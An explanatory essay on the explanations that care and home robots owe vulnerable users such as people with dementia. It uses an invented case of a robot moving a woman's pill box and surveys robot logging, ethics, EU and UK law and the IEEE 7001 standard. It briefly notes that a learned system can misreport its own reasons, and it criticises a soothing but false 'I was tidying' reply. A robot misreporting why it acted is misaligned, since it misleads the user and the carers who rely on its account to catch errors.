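# What a care or home robot owes a vulnerable user who asks why it acted

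## What happens when someone asks a home robot why it acted?

A home robot is a household machine that senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out with wheels, arms or a voice. A care robot does this for someone who needs help with daily life, whether in their own home, a care home or a hospital. Sooner or later, the robot does something its user did not expect, and the user asks why. A healthy younger owner can open an app, switch the robot off or call the manufacturer, but an older person with a failing memory may have to rely mostly on the robot's reply.

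That person is a vulnerable user, someone who depends on the robot or its operator and is less able than most to check, refuse or correct what it does, for example because of frailty or memory loss. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Dementia is a decline in memory, language or reasoning severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Researchers have studied people with either condition, healthy older adults and younger online volunteers, and a finding from one group may not hold for another. Many vulnerable users have a care partner, meaning a relative, friend or paid worker who helps them and may also configure or consult the robot. An on-demand answer is the reply a robot gives when the user asks why it acted, as opposed to an announcement it makes unasked.

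### The robots in late 2026

For many older adults, the closest thing to a care robot is still a smart speaker, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). Some makers have developed the idea into tabletop companions such as ElliQ. Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that some US states subsidise robot companions through public health-care programmes.

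Robots that move about are rarer. ABC News describes one, a wheeled Stretch 4, in the New Hampshire apartment of Brian Marquis, 59, who has a traumatic brain injury and dementia. Several times a day it rolls out of the hallway to prompt him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. It asks him yes-or-no questions. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the pilot. AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide them to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely.

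Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, get most of the attention. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted a little over 38,000 by the end of September, according to HumanoidMegaHub, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. That means few are in homes. The best-known home model is 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000. First deliveries to private customers were due by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service.

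Some of these machines are partly operated by people, which complicates any question about why they acted.

1X offers early owners "basic autonomy", and its *NEO* page says a company expert supervises the robot remotely, at scheduled times, on chores it has not learned. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, says more bluntly that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would run without human help.

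Reliability falls as the setting gets less controlled. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence task by task for the research group Epoch AI. One company's robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. Another company's robot had a 95% success rate on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. In February they placed none of their six household tasks, from cooking to tidying a bedroom, beyond the stage of "validated in lab", whereas robots that only need to move from place to place were already in commercial use. Small errors matter less for moving around, because a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

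In September the company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts. Robots earned no credit for part of a task, and a trial failed if a human intervened even once for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The chores were tidying toys, folding towels and making beds, so the result gives only a loose idea of how a robot would cope with a frail person's medicine.

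Even a much better robot would have many mistakes to explain. Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) gives an industry estimate of three to five years for the first jobs likely to reach ordinary homes, which include fetching objects, simple tidying and non-medical help for older people. Moving a box from one place to another would be one of these jobs.

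### Ms Hall's tablets

In an invented case, Ms Hall, who is 81 and has mild dementia, asks the robot in her home, "Why did you take my tablets away?" The robot moved her pill box because its record showed the morning dose as taken. The sensor on the lid had registered an opening at 8.05, but the camera had not recorded her swallowing the tablets. Her son had changed the schedule the day before.

These facts don't show whether she took the tablets. If she did, moving the box may have prevented a second dose. If she opened the lid and then forgot what she was doing, the robot has removed medicine she still needs.

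### From the lid to the moved box

The robot senses the lid, interprets what it senses, decides what to do and then moves the box. Its reason for moving the box can be lost at any of these stages. The event log, a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, was told, decided and did, preserves that reason.

At 8.05 a switch on the lid changes state and the camera produces images. The switch reading takes almost no space to store, but keeping the images raises a privacy concern because they show the inside of someone's home. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher whom 苏 quotes, recommends that home robots process images on the device where possible and collect only what a task requires. That protects Ms Hall's privacy, but a robot that discards its images cannot later show her or her son what the camera caught and missed.

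Next, software infers what happened from the readings. Here, it turns "the lid opened" into "morning dose taken". This inference is weak because people also open pill boxes to check them, refill them or fidget. If the log keeps only the conclusion, it has no record of that uncertainty when someone later asks a question. Similarly, a system that overwrites the old schedule with the new one keeps no record that the schedule changed or that the son changed it.

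The robot then decides what to do. A simple robot may follow a written rule, such as putting the box away if the dose has been taken. Engineers can log the rule, its inputs and the time it fired, so the log contains a reason in nearly plain words. Some newer robots use a general-purpose language model for this step, and Rivière and Denain expect such models to do more of the work of working out what needs doing, where objects belong and how far a plan has got. The model's text output is easy to store, but a stored sentence about a plan does not prove what produced the plan.

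Reasons are hardest to record in a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix* links two such networks. The slow one handles high-level goals and passes its result to the fast one as a latent representation, a set of numbers with no wording attached. The fast one converts those numbers into movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, in which the fast network takes input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and the robot's sense of its own posture, and commands every joint from the legs to the individual fingers. Five seconds of reaching for a pill box would involve a thousand rounds of commands. A log could hold all of them without a single line that Ms Hall or an engineer could read as a reason. Another component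 then has to compose the spoken answer, and a learned system can misreport its own reasons.

When a remote operator controls the robot, the reason for an action may be the operator's. If a person in a headset had moved the box, a truthful answer would have to say so first, and the log would need to record who was in control and when.

### Four questions in one word

When Ms Hall asks the robot, "Why did you take my tablets away?", she may want an explanation of what caused it to act, or a justification, offered to her as the person affected, of why the action was right or permitted. She may also want to know what the robot was trying to achieve, or whether the box will be gone again tomorrow.

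| What she may be asking | What would answer it | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | The reading, record or instruction that led to the action | The record showed the dose as taken, on the strength of a lid opening at 8.05 |
| What was it for? | The goal | Presumably to prevent a second dose |
| Who allowed it? | The person or rule that gave permission, and whether she agreed | Whoever set the robot up to move the box; the log should show whether her son's change played a part |
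| Will it happen again? | A forecast, and what would alter it | Yes, if a lid opening still counts as a dose tomorrow |

*Understandable Robots* (Kumar, 2021), a doctoral research proposal, makes one of these distinctions, between explanations of a robot's goals and explanations of its beliefs. In one of its examples, a person laying a table asks a robot for a glass, and the robot heads by mistake for the cupboard full of plates. "I am fetching your glass" would be a true statement of the goal, but it would leave the mistake hidden. Ms Hall faces the same problem. "I want to keep you safe from a double dose" gives a sensible purpose but leaves out the belief that may be false, that she has had the first dose. Of the four possible replies, the one about purpose is probably the most soothing and the least useful for catching an error.

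Kumar also reviews earlier systems that report a robot's current status, its reasoning and what it expects to come next, which covers the question about tomorrow. The question of permission fits this work less easily, because the setting is usually a shared task in which the human gives the robot an order and so doesn't need to ask who authorised it. In a home with a care partner, the person who gave the instruction may not be the one who lives with the result. Ms Hall seems to mind the result, since she uses the words "take away".

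### What a body changes

People also ask software that has no body why it acted, such as a program that turned down their loan. But a robot acts on the objects and people within its reach, and it can hurt someone. ABC News notes that humanoids still pose a physical danger to people with limited mobility if the robot trips and falls. A robot helping someone out of a chair has its hands on them, so if they ask why, it should stop or finish the movement safely before it explains.

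Some actions also cannot be undone. The robot can put a pill box back in seconds, but once Ms Hall has missed her eight o'clock dose, the robot cannot give it to her on time. How much the answer matters therefore depends partly on when she gets it. At 8.10 a good answer might lead her to check the compartment, but by the evening it could only explain what went wrong.

The room is also shared. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* states that most useful physical work happens in spaces where people and objects are constantly moving, and 苏 adds that older people, children and pets may enter a home robot's working area at any time. By the time Ms Hall asks her question, the scene that led to the action may have changed. She may have seen only the robot leaving with her box and formed her own view of what it was doing. Other people in the room can also hear a spoken reply, so if a neighbour is visiting,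 an accurate account of her morning medication reveals private information.

### Four tests of an answer

Ethics and law both supply grounds for owing Ms Hall an answer. Whether the answer is adequate comes down to four tests.

The answer should be faithful, meaning it names what actually caused the action, not just a plausible reason. "I was tidying the table" would be unfaithful, however natural it sounded, because the robot moved the box in response to the dose record.

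The user should be able to understand the robot's explanation. "Dose status set to taken following lid event, 08:05" accurately states the cause, but someone with mild dementia who is upset about her tablets is unlikely to understand it. "I moved them because I thought you had taken them" gives the same cause in words she is more likely to understand.

The robot's answer should be honest about uncertainty. A sensor on the pillbox lid can't establish that the user has taken her tablets, so the robot shouldn't tell her that she has. A speaker is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If the robot tells her on a hundred mornings that she has almost certainly taken her dose, and on thirty of them the tablets are still in the box, then its "almost certainly" is badly calibrated, even though it was right more often than not. An honest reply would mention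 that the lid opened and that the robot did not see her take anything.

Finally, the answer should be open to dispute. Contestability is the user's practical ability to dispute an action, have the dispute considered and get the action stopped, reversed or corrected. If Ms Hall replies that she has not had her tablets, somebody or something has to check the compartment before the record is accepted. If she is right, the record has to change, and she has to get her tablets back or speak to someone who can advise her about a late dose.

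## Why is the person owed an answer, and what do laws and standards require?

Ms Hall can dispute the robot's record of her morning dose only if she knows what it contains. The best-known philosophical argument for a right to explanation, in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), starts from this link between knowing a reason and being able to act on it. Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules that govern you, adjusting your behaviour to them and getting mistakes corrected. But an answer does not help some users do any of this, because they cannot follow it or will forget it within ten minutes. Any account of what a robot's makers and operators owe must apply to these users too.

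### Answers as a means of self-defence

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rights limit what people and institutions may do at their own discretion. To count as a right, a limit must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably refuse. Vredenburgh argues that requiring explanations meets these conditions in hierarchies people cannot avoid, such as the criminal justice and welfare systems, where some people make rules for others and know things the others do not.

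One of Vredenburgh's cases shows why a bare fact is not enough. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on an employer's personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants lack that kind of help and would not have known what to make of the score. Ms Hall would have the same problem if the robot told her only that her dose status was "taken".

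On this argument, institutions mainly owe people the rule they apply and the reasons for it, and only sometimes the full history of one decision. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that detected welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. It wrongly accused many people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without seeing how the system had handled their own files. For Ms Hall, the equivalent explanation would be "When the lid opens, I count the dose as taken and put the box away." Her son could spot the flaw in that rule without any data from that morning, although someone would still have to look in the box to check whether she had taken the dose.

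The argument fits a care home better than a private house. A resident cannot easily leave, and the home's managers set rules for her. A robot that a son buys for his mother is not part of such an institution, even if she has just as little say. Vredenburgh also excludes low-stakes decisions, so nobody would owe Ms Hall an explanation each time the robot straightens a cushion.

Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates for people who cannot use an explanation unaided. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker to ring and ask which form was missing. Ms Hall's son is her obvious advocate, but he changed the schedule, so he may have to explain a decision that was partly his own. A care-home employee would have the same conflict, so Ms Hall may need someone with no stake in the matter. The argument also has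 a gap, because if only an advocate can use the explanation, the robot could send it to the advocate and tell Ms Hall nothing.

### Reasons for the person under someone's power

Scanlon's own moral theory, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives a broader reason to answer the person. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so anyone who uses power over a person must be able to justify that use to them. Ms Hall could reasonably reject a rule that lets a robot take away her medicine because a lid moved, but she would find it harder to reject one that requires the robot to check the compartment first and tell her what it found.

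Scanlon allows for people who cannot follow such reasoning by having a trustee consider what they could reasonably reject if they were able to understand the question. This protects Ms Hall however far her dementia advances, but it does so by limiting which rules can be chosen, and a rule can be justifiable to her without anyone telling her about it.

Rainer Forst comes closer to requiring a reply. In *The Right to Justification* (English translation, 2012), he argues that every person has a basic claim to reasons for what others impose on them. Those reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others, and general, so that nobody ignores the objections of someone affected. Ms Hall's son would probably not accept a machine that removed his tablets without telling him. He might object that, unlike her, he does not have dementia. That difference could justify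 supervising her medicine more closely, but it is a poor reason to tell her nothing.

Forst bases a person's claim to be given reasons on the human capacity to ask for and give them. Dementia gradually weakens that capacity, but a person who asks "Why did you take my tablets away?" is using it, even if she could not follow a long reply or remember a short one.

Seth Lazar similarly argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people in general must be able to know how public power works and to challenge it. A health programme that places subsidised robots in people's homes exercises such power more clearly than a son who buys one.

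### Dependence and dementia

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that if one person's interests are vulnerable to another's choices, the other has a special responsibility to protect them, and that this responsibility grows with how much the other can affect those interests. Parents and doctors have such duties whether or not they promised anything. The argument does not depend on the user's reasoning. Ms Hall's inability to check the pill box therefore increases what the people behind the robot owe her.

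But protecting someone doesn't always require telling them the truth. A carer could return the tablets, tell Ms Hall that the robot was tidying and claim to have looked after her interests. Goodin's account of exploitation gives part of the reason to tell her the truth anyway. He argues that exploitation is easiest when one party controls something the other needs and can give or withhold it at will. A soothing lie leaves that control in place and makes it harder to notice, while a true answer that a nurse can check against the event log limits it.

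In their 2014 collection *Vulnerability*, Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish between sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age and health. Ms Hall's memory loss is an example. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as living alone with a robot whose settings only her son can change. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abuse or injustice, or from help that makes matters worse. If her son brought in the robot to prevent double doses, and it now removes medicine she needs and she can't find out why, the robot's help is itself putting her in danger.

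The distinction helps someone who cannot use an answer, because it shows what other people can still change. No reply will restore Ms Hall's memory, but her son or the maker can set the robot to leave the box within reach until someone has looked inside.

None of this fully explains why the robot should answer Ms Hall herself if she will neither remember the answer nor act on it. Tom Kitwood, a British psychologist who studied dementia care, offers a reason. In *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997), he describes personhood as a status that people give one another through their relationships, and argues that carers can take it away from someone with dementia, usually without malice. His list of harmful habits includes carrying on as if people were not there, imposing things on them, deceiving them to make them comply, and "outpacing" them by giving them information too fast to follow. The robot would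 repeat the first two habits if it took the tablets away in silence and sent the reason to her son's phone, and it would outpace her if it recited its log.

On this view, a short, true answer has value even if it changes nothing about the tablets, because it treats Ms Hall as someone entitled to reasons. The idea applies less directly to robots, because Kitwood was writing about recognition by other people, which a robot cannot give. The people who design and configure the robot can give it, and they decide whether the robot will answer her.

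Professionals disagree about how far such respect should go. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 clinicians, researchers and care managers in Switzerland, Italy and Germany about technology for people with dementia. Most favoured advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they can still decide. Participants also noted that someone may later withdraw that consent or show distress, and one said that if a patient now dislikes a robot, others must respect that as a decision. One doctor worried that pet-shaped robots deceive patients, while another participant thought the patient's comfort mattered most. All 20 were professionals, so their answers don't show what people with dementia would choose.

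Goodin's and Kitwood's arguments are therefore the main reasons to answer a user who cannot use the answer to defend herself. Vredenburgh's argument explains why someone else should receive a fuller answer.

### Who owes the answer

The duty to answer falls on the people and organisations behind the robot, because the robot itself has no obligations and nobody can blame or punish it. When it gives an explanation, it does so on their behalf, much as a letter delivers a bank's answer. Vredenburgh's right is a claim against decision-makers, and Ms Hall's case has several. The maker chose what the robot would log and whether it could answer questions. Her son set the schedule. Someone, perhaps at the factory, decided that an open lid would count as a dose. In a care home, managers would also have chosen the robot and written the medication policy.

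With this many parties involved, each can blame another. Goodin's principle suggests that each should answer for what they could have changed. The maker has to ensure that the log is complete and the reply accurate, because neither Ms Hall nor her son can inspect the software. Her son can explain why he changed the schedule. If a company employee was steering the robot at the time, the company has to account for what that person did. A care home that is paid to look after her should also have a person answer when the robot can't.

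### Is a reliable robot enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that doctors often have good reason to value proven accuracy over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. By the same reasoning, a maker should spend its money on proving that the robot handles medicine safely, which would help a frail user more than a well-phrased reply.

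Home robots do not yet have such a record, as Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes showed on chores much simpler than managing tablets. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between justifying the use of a system at all, which experts can do from its overall performance, and being able to contest a single decision. A robot that is right on 999 mornings out of 1,000 may well be worth having, but Ms Hall needs to know whether it is right today. She cannot learn that from its success rate, or find out who gave the robot permission to touch her tablets.

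Other critics doubt the right itself. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote describe a worry common among these critics, that the right holds algorithms to a standard nobody applies to human services. That worry seems weaker in a home, because if a paid carer removed Ms Hall's tablets and refused to say why, her family would have good grounds to complain.

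A more troublesome objection, which Huang and Grote attribute to Taylor, is that algorithmic explanations may miss the context or the factors that made the difference. This is a serious problem for a robot driven by a neural network with no readable reason in its log. One response is to keep such a network away from decisions about medicine. Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion for institutions, arguing that where a decision carries high stakes and can harm people, the right to an explanation rules out procedures so opaque that nobody can work out how to comply with them. Such limits would restrict what robots may do, to the disadvantage of some users who would happily accept a capable robot without explanations.

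### Data protection law

Current law entitles Ms Hall to parts of an answer, but most of them would come too late for an eight o'clock dose. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It binds the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Ms Hall's son's use of the robot probably falls under the exemption for purely household activity. A manufacturer that keeps her dose records on its servers for its own purposes cannot rely on that exemption.

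Article 15 entitles Ms Hall to a copy of her personal data, which would include the lid opening at 8.05 and the entry that marked her dose as taken. Under Article 12 the controller must reply in clear and plain language, normally within a month and free of charge. It can take two months longer if the request is complex. These deadlines suit an investigation into a pattern of missed doses, but they are too long to help someone who is without her tablets now.

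Article 15 also gives access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), notes that lawyers dispute whether this wording creates a right to explanation. The wording applies at least to the decisions that Article 22 restricts, which a system makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

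The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the controller must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the person could not be expected to understand it. If the controller claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

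The court added that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote are sceptical of such counterfactual explanations when the error lies in the data. "If your dose had not been recorded as taken, I would have left the box" may be true, but Ms Hall still would not know whether the record was right.

Locking away heart medicine for a day might affect a person as significantly as a refusal of credit, but moving a pill box across a room for ten minutes probably would not. If a remote operator made the decision, Article 22 would not apply, because the decision was not solely automated.

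Ms Hall's rights also depend on where she lives. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit more automated decisions. They still require safeguards for significant decisions, including information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it. British courts may take the 2025 EU ruling into account but need not follow it. The European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on the article should check the current text.

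### The AI Act after the postponement

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). It does not appear to cover Ms Hall. The decision must come from a deployer, which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as her son. The decision must also be based on a high-risk system in Annex III, which lists uses in recruitment and access to essential services, among others, but not fetching and carrying. Annex III does list emotion recognition, so a care home that restricted a resident's movements because its robot had classified her as agitated might owe her an explanation.

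In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 before then.

The Omnibus did postpone Article 14, on human oversight. It will require makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 14 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. But most home robots are machinery, which the Omnibus moved into a part of the Act where Article 14 has no direct effect. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery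 law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that counts as a medical device, perhaps because its maker sells it for managing treatment, could still come under Article 14 if it needs outside certification.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. The definition excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance and has no bearing on safety, but it includes AI whose failure would endanger health. Bringing someone a newspaper is a convenience, but managing their tablets is much harder to describe that way, because a wrong inference by the robot can leave them without medicine.

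Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems in any risk class to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered by the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

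A person with dementia may take the robot for a nurse, even if it is obvious to a visitor that it is a machine. Another law firm, Covington, found that the draft guidelines took account of whether the audience might include older or disabled people. The final version calls for accessible notices and special consideration for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, according to the compliance company TrustArc.

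Ms Hall learns from such a notice what kind of thing is talking to her, but not why it acts. Article 50 also does not require a similar notice when a human is steering the robot. If a machine moves the box and never communicates with her, even the first notice may not be required, because the Slovenian regulator AKOS treats direct communication with a person as a condition of the duty.

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation and materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists it among the prohibitions in force since 2 February 2025. A robot that used Ms Hall's confusion to talk her into emptying her savings account could break this rule. Falsely telling her "I was tidying" probably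 would not, unless it led her to do something dangerous, such as skip medicine she needed.

### Machines that must announce their plans

Product-safety law comes closest to imposing a legal duty to answer "why". The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6 of its Annex III covers machines with some autonomy whose behaviour can change through learning. Where relevant, makers must design these machines to respond to people appropriately and to communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

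This could have helped Ms Hall before the robot moved the box. If it had said "I'm putting your tablets away because I think you've taken them", she could have objected. But the duty concerns planned actions, so it does not clearly extend to a question she asks afterwards. It also concerns operators, and she probably counts as one when she gives the robot an order, but less clearly when it moves her belongings on her son's instructions.

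The same annex requires some safety software to keep data about its decisions for a year, but only so that a national authority can check that the machine complies. That rule doesn't give Ms Hall access to her log. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, although the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply. Makers therefore have to work out for themselves how to explain a robot's actions so that someone with memory loss can understand.

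### Disability and mental capacity

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments, which will often include people with dementia. The EU and the UK are parties. Article 9 requires states to make information and technology more accessible, and Article 12 requires them to give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. Article 21 requires states to urge private companies that serve the public to provide information in accessible forms. These duties fall on states, so Ms Hall could not use the convention to sue a robot maker for a confusing reply, but it can still shape the laws that bind the maker.

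In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for people who cannot make them. It was not written with robots in mind, but sections 1 to 3 give a practical account of what it takes to use information. Under section 1, others must assume that a person has capacity unless they establish that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and they cannot treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. Anything they do on behalf of someone who lacks capacity must be in her best interests, and they must consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

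Section 2 ties capacity to a particular matter at a particular time. Ms Hall may be unable to manage her investments but still able to say at ten in the morning that she wants her tablets where she can see them. An assessor cannot infer incapacity from her age, appearance or diagnosis alone.

Section 3 of the Act requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of each choice, or of making none. A person counts as understanding it if she can follow an explanation in simple language or with visual aids. She needs to retain it only long enough to decide, and she can communicate by any means, which could include a nod.

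The four abilities make a good checklist for the robot's answer about the pill box. Suppose it says, "The lid opened, but I didn't see you take your tablets. Shall we look in the box?" Ms Hall has to hold two facts in mind for a few seconds. She can weigh them by looking in the box, and answer by reaching for the lid. She does not need to remember the exchange by lunch. If she cannot follow a reply, the duty to take all practicable steps suggests trying a better one before drawing conclusions about her.

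The Act also affects what people may instruct the robot to do. A machine cannot hold a reasonable belief about Ms Hall's best interests, so whoever uses it to make decisions for her remains responsible. If she has capacity in this matter and wants the box on the table, her son cannot use a robot to remove it just because he thinks her choice is unwise.

The UN committee that oversees the disability convention rejects tests like section 3 as grounds for denying people legal capacity. In its first general comment, in 2014, it called for supported decision-making instead of having others decide for the person. This criticism hardly applies to a designer who uses the four abilities to improve an answer, but it would apply if the robot used them to decide which users it could stop answering.

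Many ordinary robot actions escape these rules one by one:

| Rule | Ordinary action probably outside it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Steering round her chair, with no stored record | There are no personal data to request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reminding her to drink | The effect is too slight |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Nagging her to exercise | It is unlikely to cause significant harm |
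| AI Act, Article 14 | Bringing her a newspaper | The robot is not high-risk for doing so |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Switching off a lamp without speaking | The duty is to disclose the AI, not its reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Moving her pill box at home | The use is not in Annex III, and her son is not a deployer |
| Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.6 | Answering a question about yesterday | The duty covers planned actions |
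| UN disability convention | A private maker's robot ignoring her question | The convention binds states |
| Mental Capacity Act | Vacuuming the hall | Nobody is making a decision on her behalf |

### The "why" function in IEEE 7001

Engineers have described an on-demand answer more precisely than legislators have. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency for several groups, including users, accident investigators and the general public. The levels for users run from 0 to 5. Under the standard, an explanation must be honest, address the causes of what the system did, and come in a form meaningful to the person receiving it.

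| Level | What the user gets | What it could mean for Ms Hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot moves the box and cannot account for it |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A booklet says that the robot tracks doses by the lid |
| 2 | Interactive training material | She and her son rehearse a morning dose |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity, at the user's request | She asks why it moved the box and hears about the lid |
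| 4 | An answer about what the system would do in a given situation | She asks what happens if she opens the lid and takes nothing |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and the context | The robot explains as it goes, in words that suit her that day |

Level 3, the user-initiated "why" function, closely matches Ms Hall's question, but it covers only the robot's most recent activity. If she notices the missing box half an hour later, when the robot has moved on to the washing-up, the answer will be about the washing-up. Level 4 might do more to prevent a repeat, since a question about an opened lid and an untouched dose would expose the faulty rule. That question would be hard for someone with dementia to think of, and a care partner is more likely to ask it.

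Reaching a higher level does not by itself make an answer adequate. The standard requires honesty and a meaningful form, which match the tests of faithfulness and understanding. But its user levels do not require the robot to state how sure it is, and they provide no way to get the tablets back. The standard also does not require makers of care robots to reach any particular level, though a buyer, such as a health service, could write level 3 into a contract.

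Ethical guidance on robots for vulnerable users concentrates on explaining the device as a whole. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 publications relevant to robots that coach older adults on their health. It recommends clear explanations of how a device works and what it is for, repeated requests for consent with reminders about the technology, and an emergency stop button. The reminders would help someone who has forgotten the first explanation, but she would still need to be told why the robot took a particular action.

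Safety standards for care robots require less. ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, covers machines that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry a person. It deals with hazards such as collisions, falls and incorrect autonomous decisions, and with the instructions and warnings that makers must supply. It includes no equivalent of the "why" function. A maker could comply with it and build a safe robot that cannot tell Ms Hall why her pill box has gone.

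## What do older people want a robot to tell them?

A maker that adds the "why" function in IEEE 7001 still has to decide how long the answer should be, which evidence to include and what tone to use. Researchers have only recently begun to ask older people about these choices. Their studies are mostly small, and the findings differ on several points, partly because the studies cover different machines in different situations. The robots and voice assistants studied fetch things, give reminders or raise alarms, but none takes away a person's belongings, as Ms Hall's robot did.

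### Eight homes and a slow robot

For *When to Explain* (2026), Love, Bermejo and colleagues took an earlier model of the Stretch robot into the homes of eight people with a mean age of 82. They all lived in sheltered housing for independent older adults, so their views can't represent those of people with dementia.

Each person asked the robot to fetch an object five times. The researchers made the robot fail to grasp the object in the third trial and fail to reach its destination in the fourth. They also varied what it said, having it describe its route, warn that it might fail, give progress updates or simply report the result.

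The robot's talking entertained people at first, but they soon cared more about whether it could do the job. They wanted it to work quickly and keep out of their way. One participant wanted it to just go for the bottle and said, "don't overwhelm me any further".

Participants wanted to hear more when the robot failed. The explanation can be one sentence long and still name a cause the person can check. For example, one participant wanted the robot to say that it had tried to grab the orange but there was an obstacle, so that someone could go and look.

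In the last trial, the researchers tried to find out how participants thought the robot made its decisions. The participants were not very interested. They knew their own homes and preferred to tell the robot where things were. One asked whether it would be faster to say that the remote control was in the bedroom. Ms Hall might feel the same. Saying "I only opened the lid to look" would correct the record sooner than discussing the robot's reasoning, provided the robot could accept the correction.

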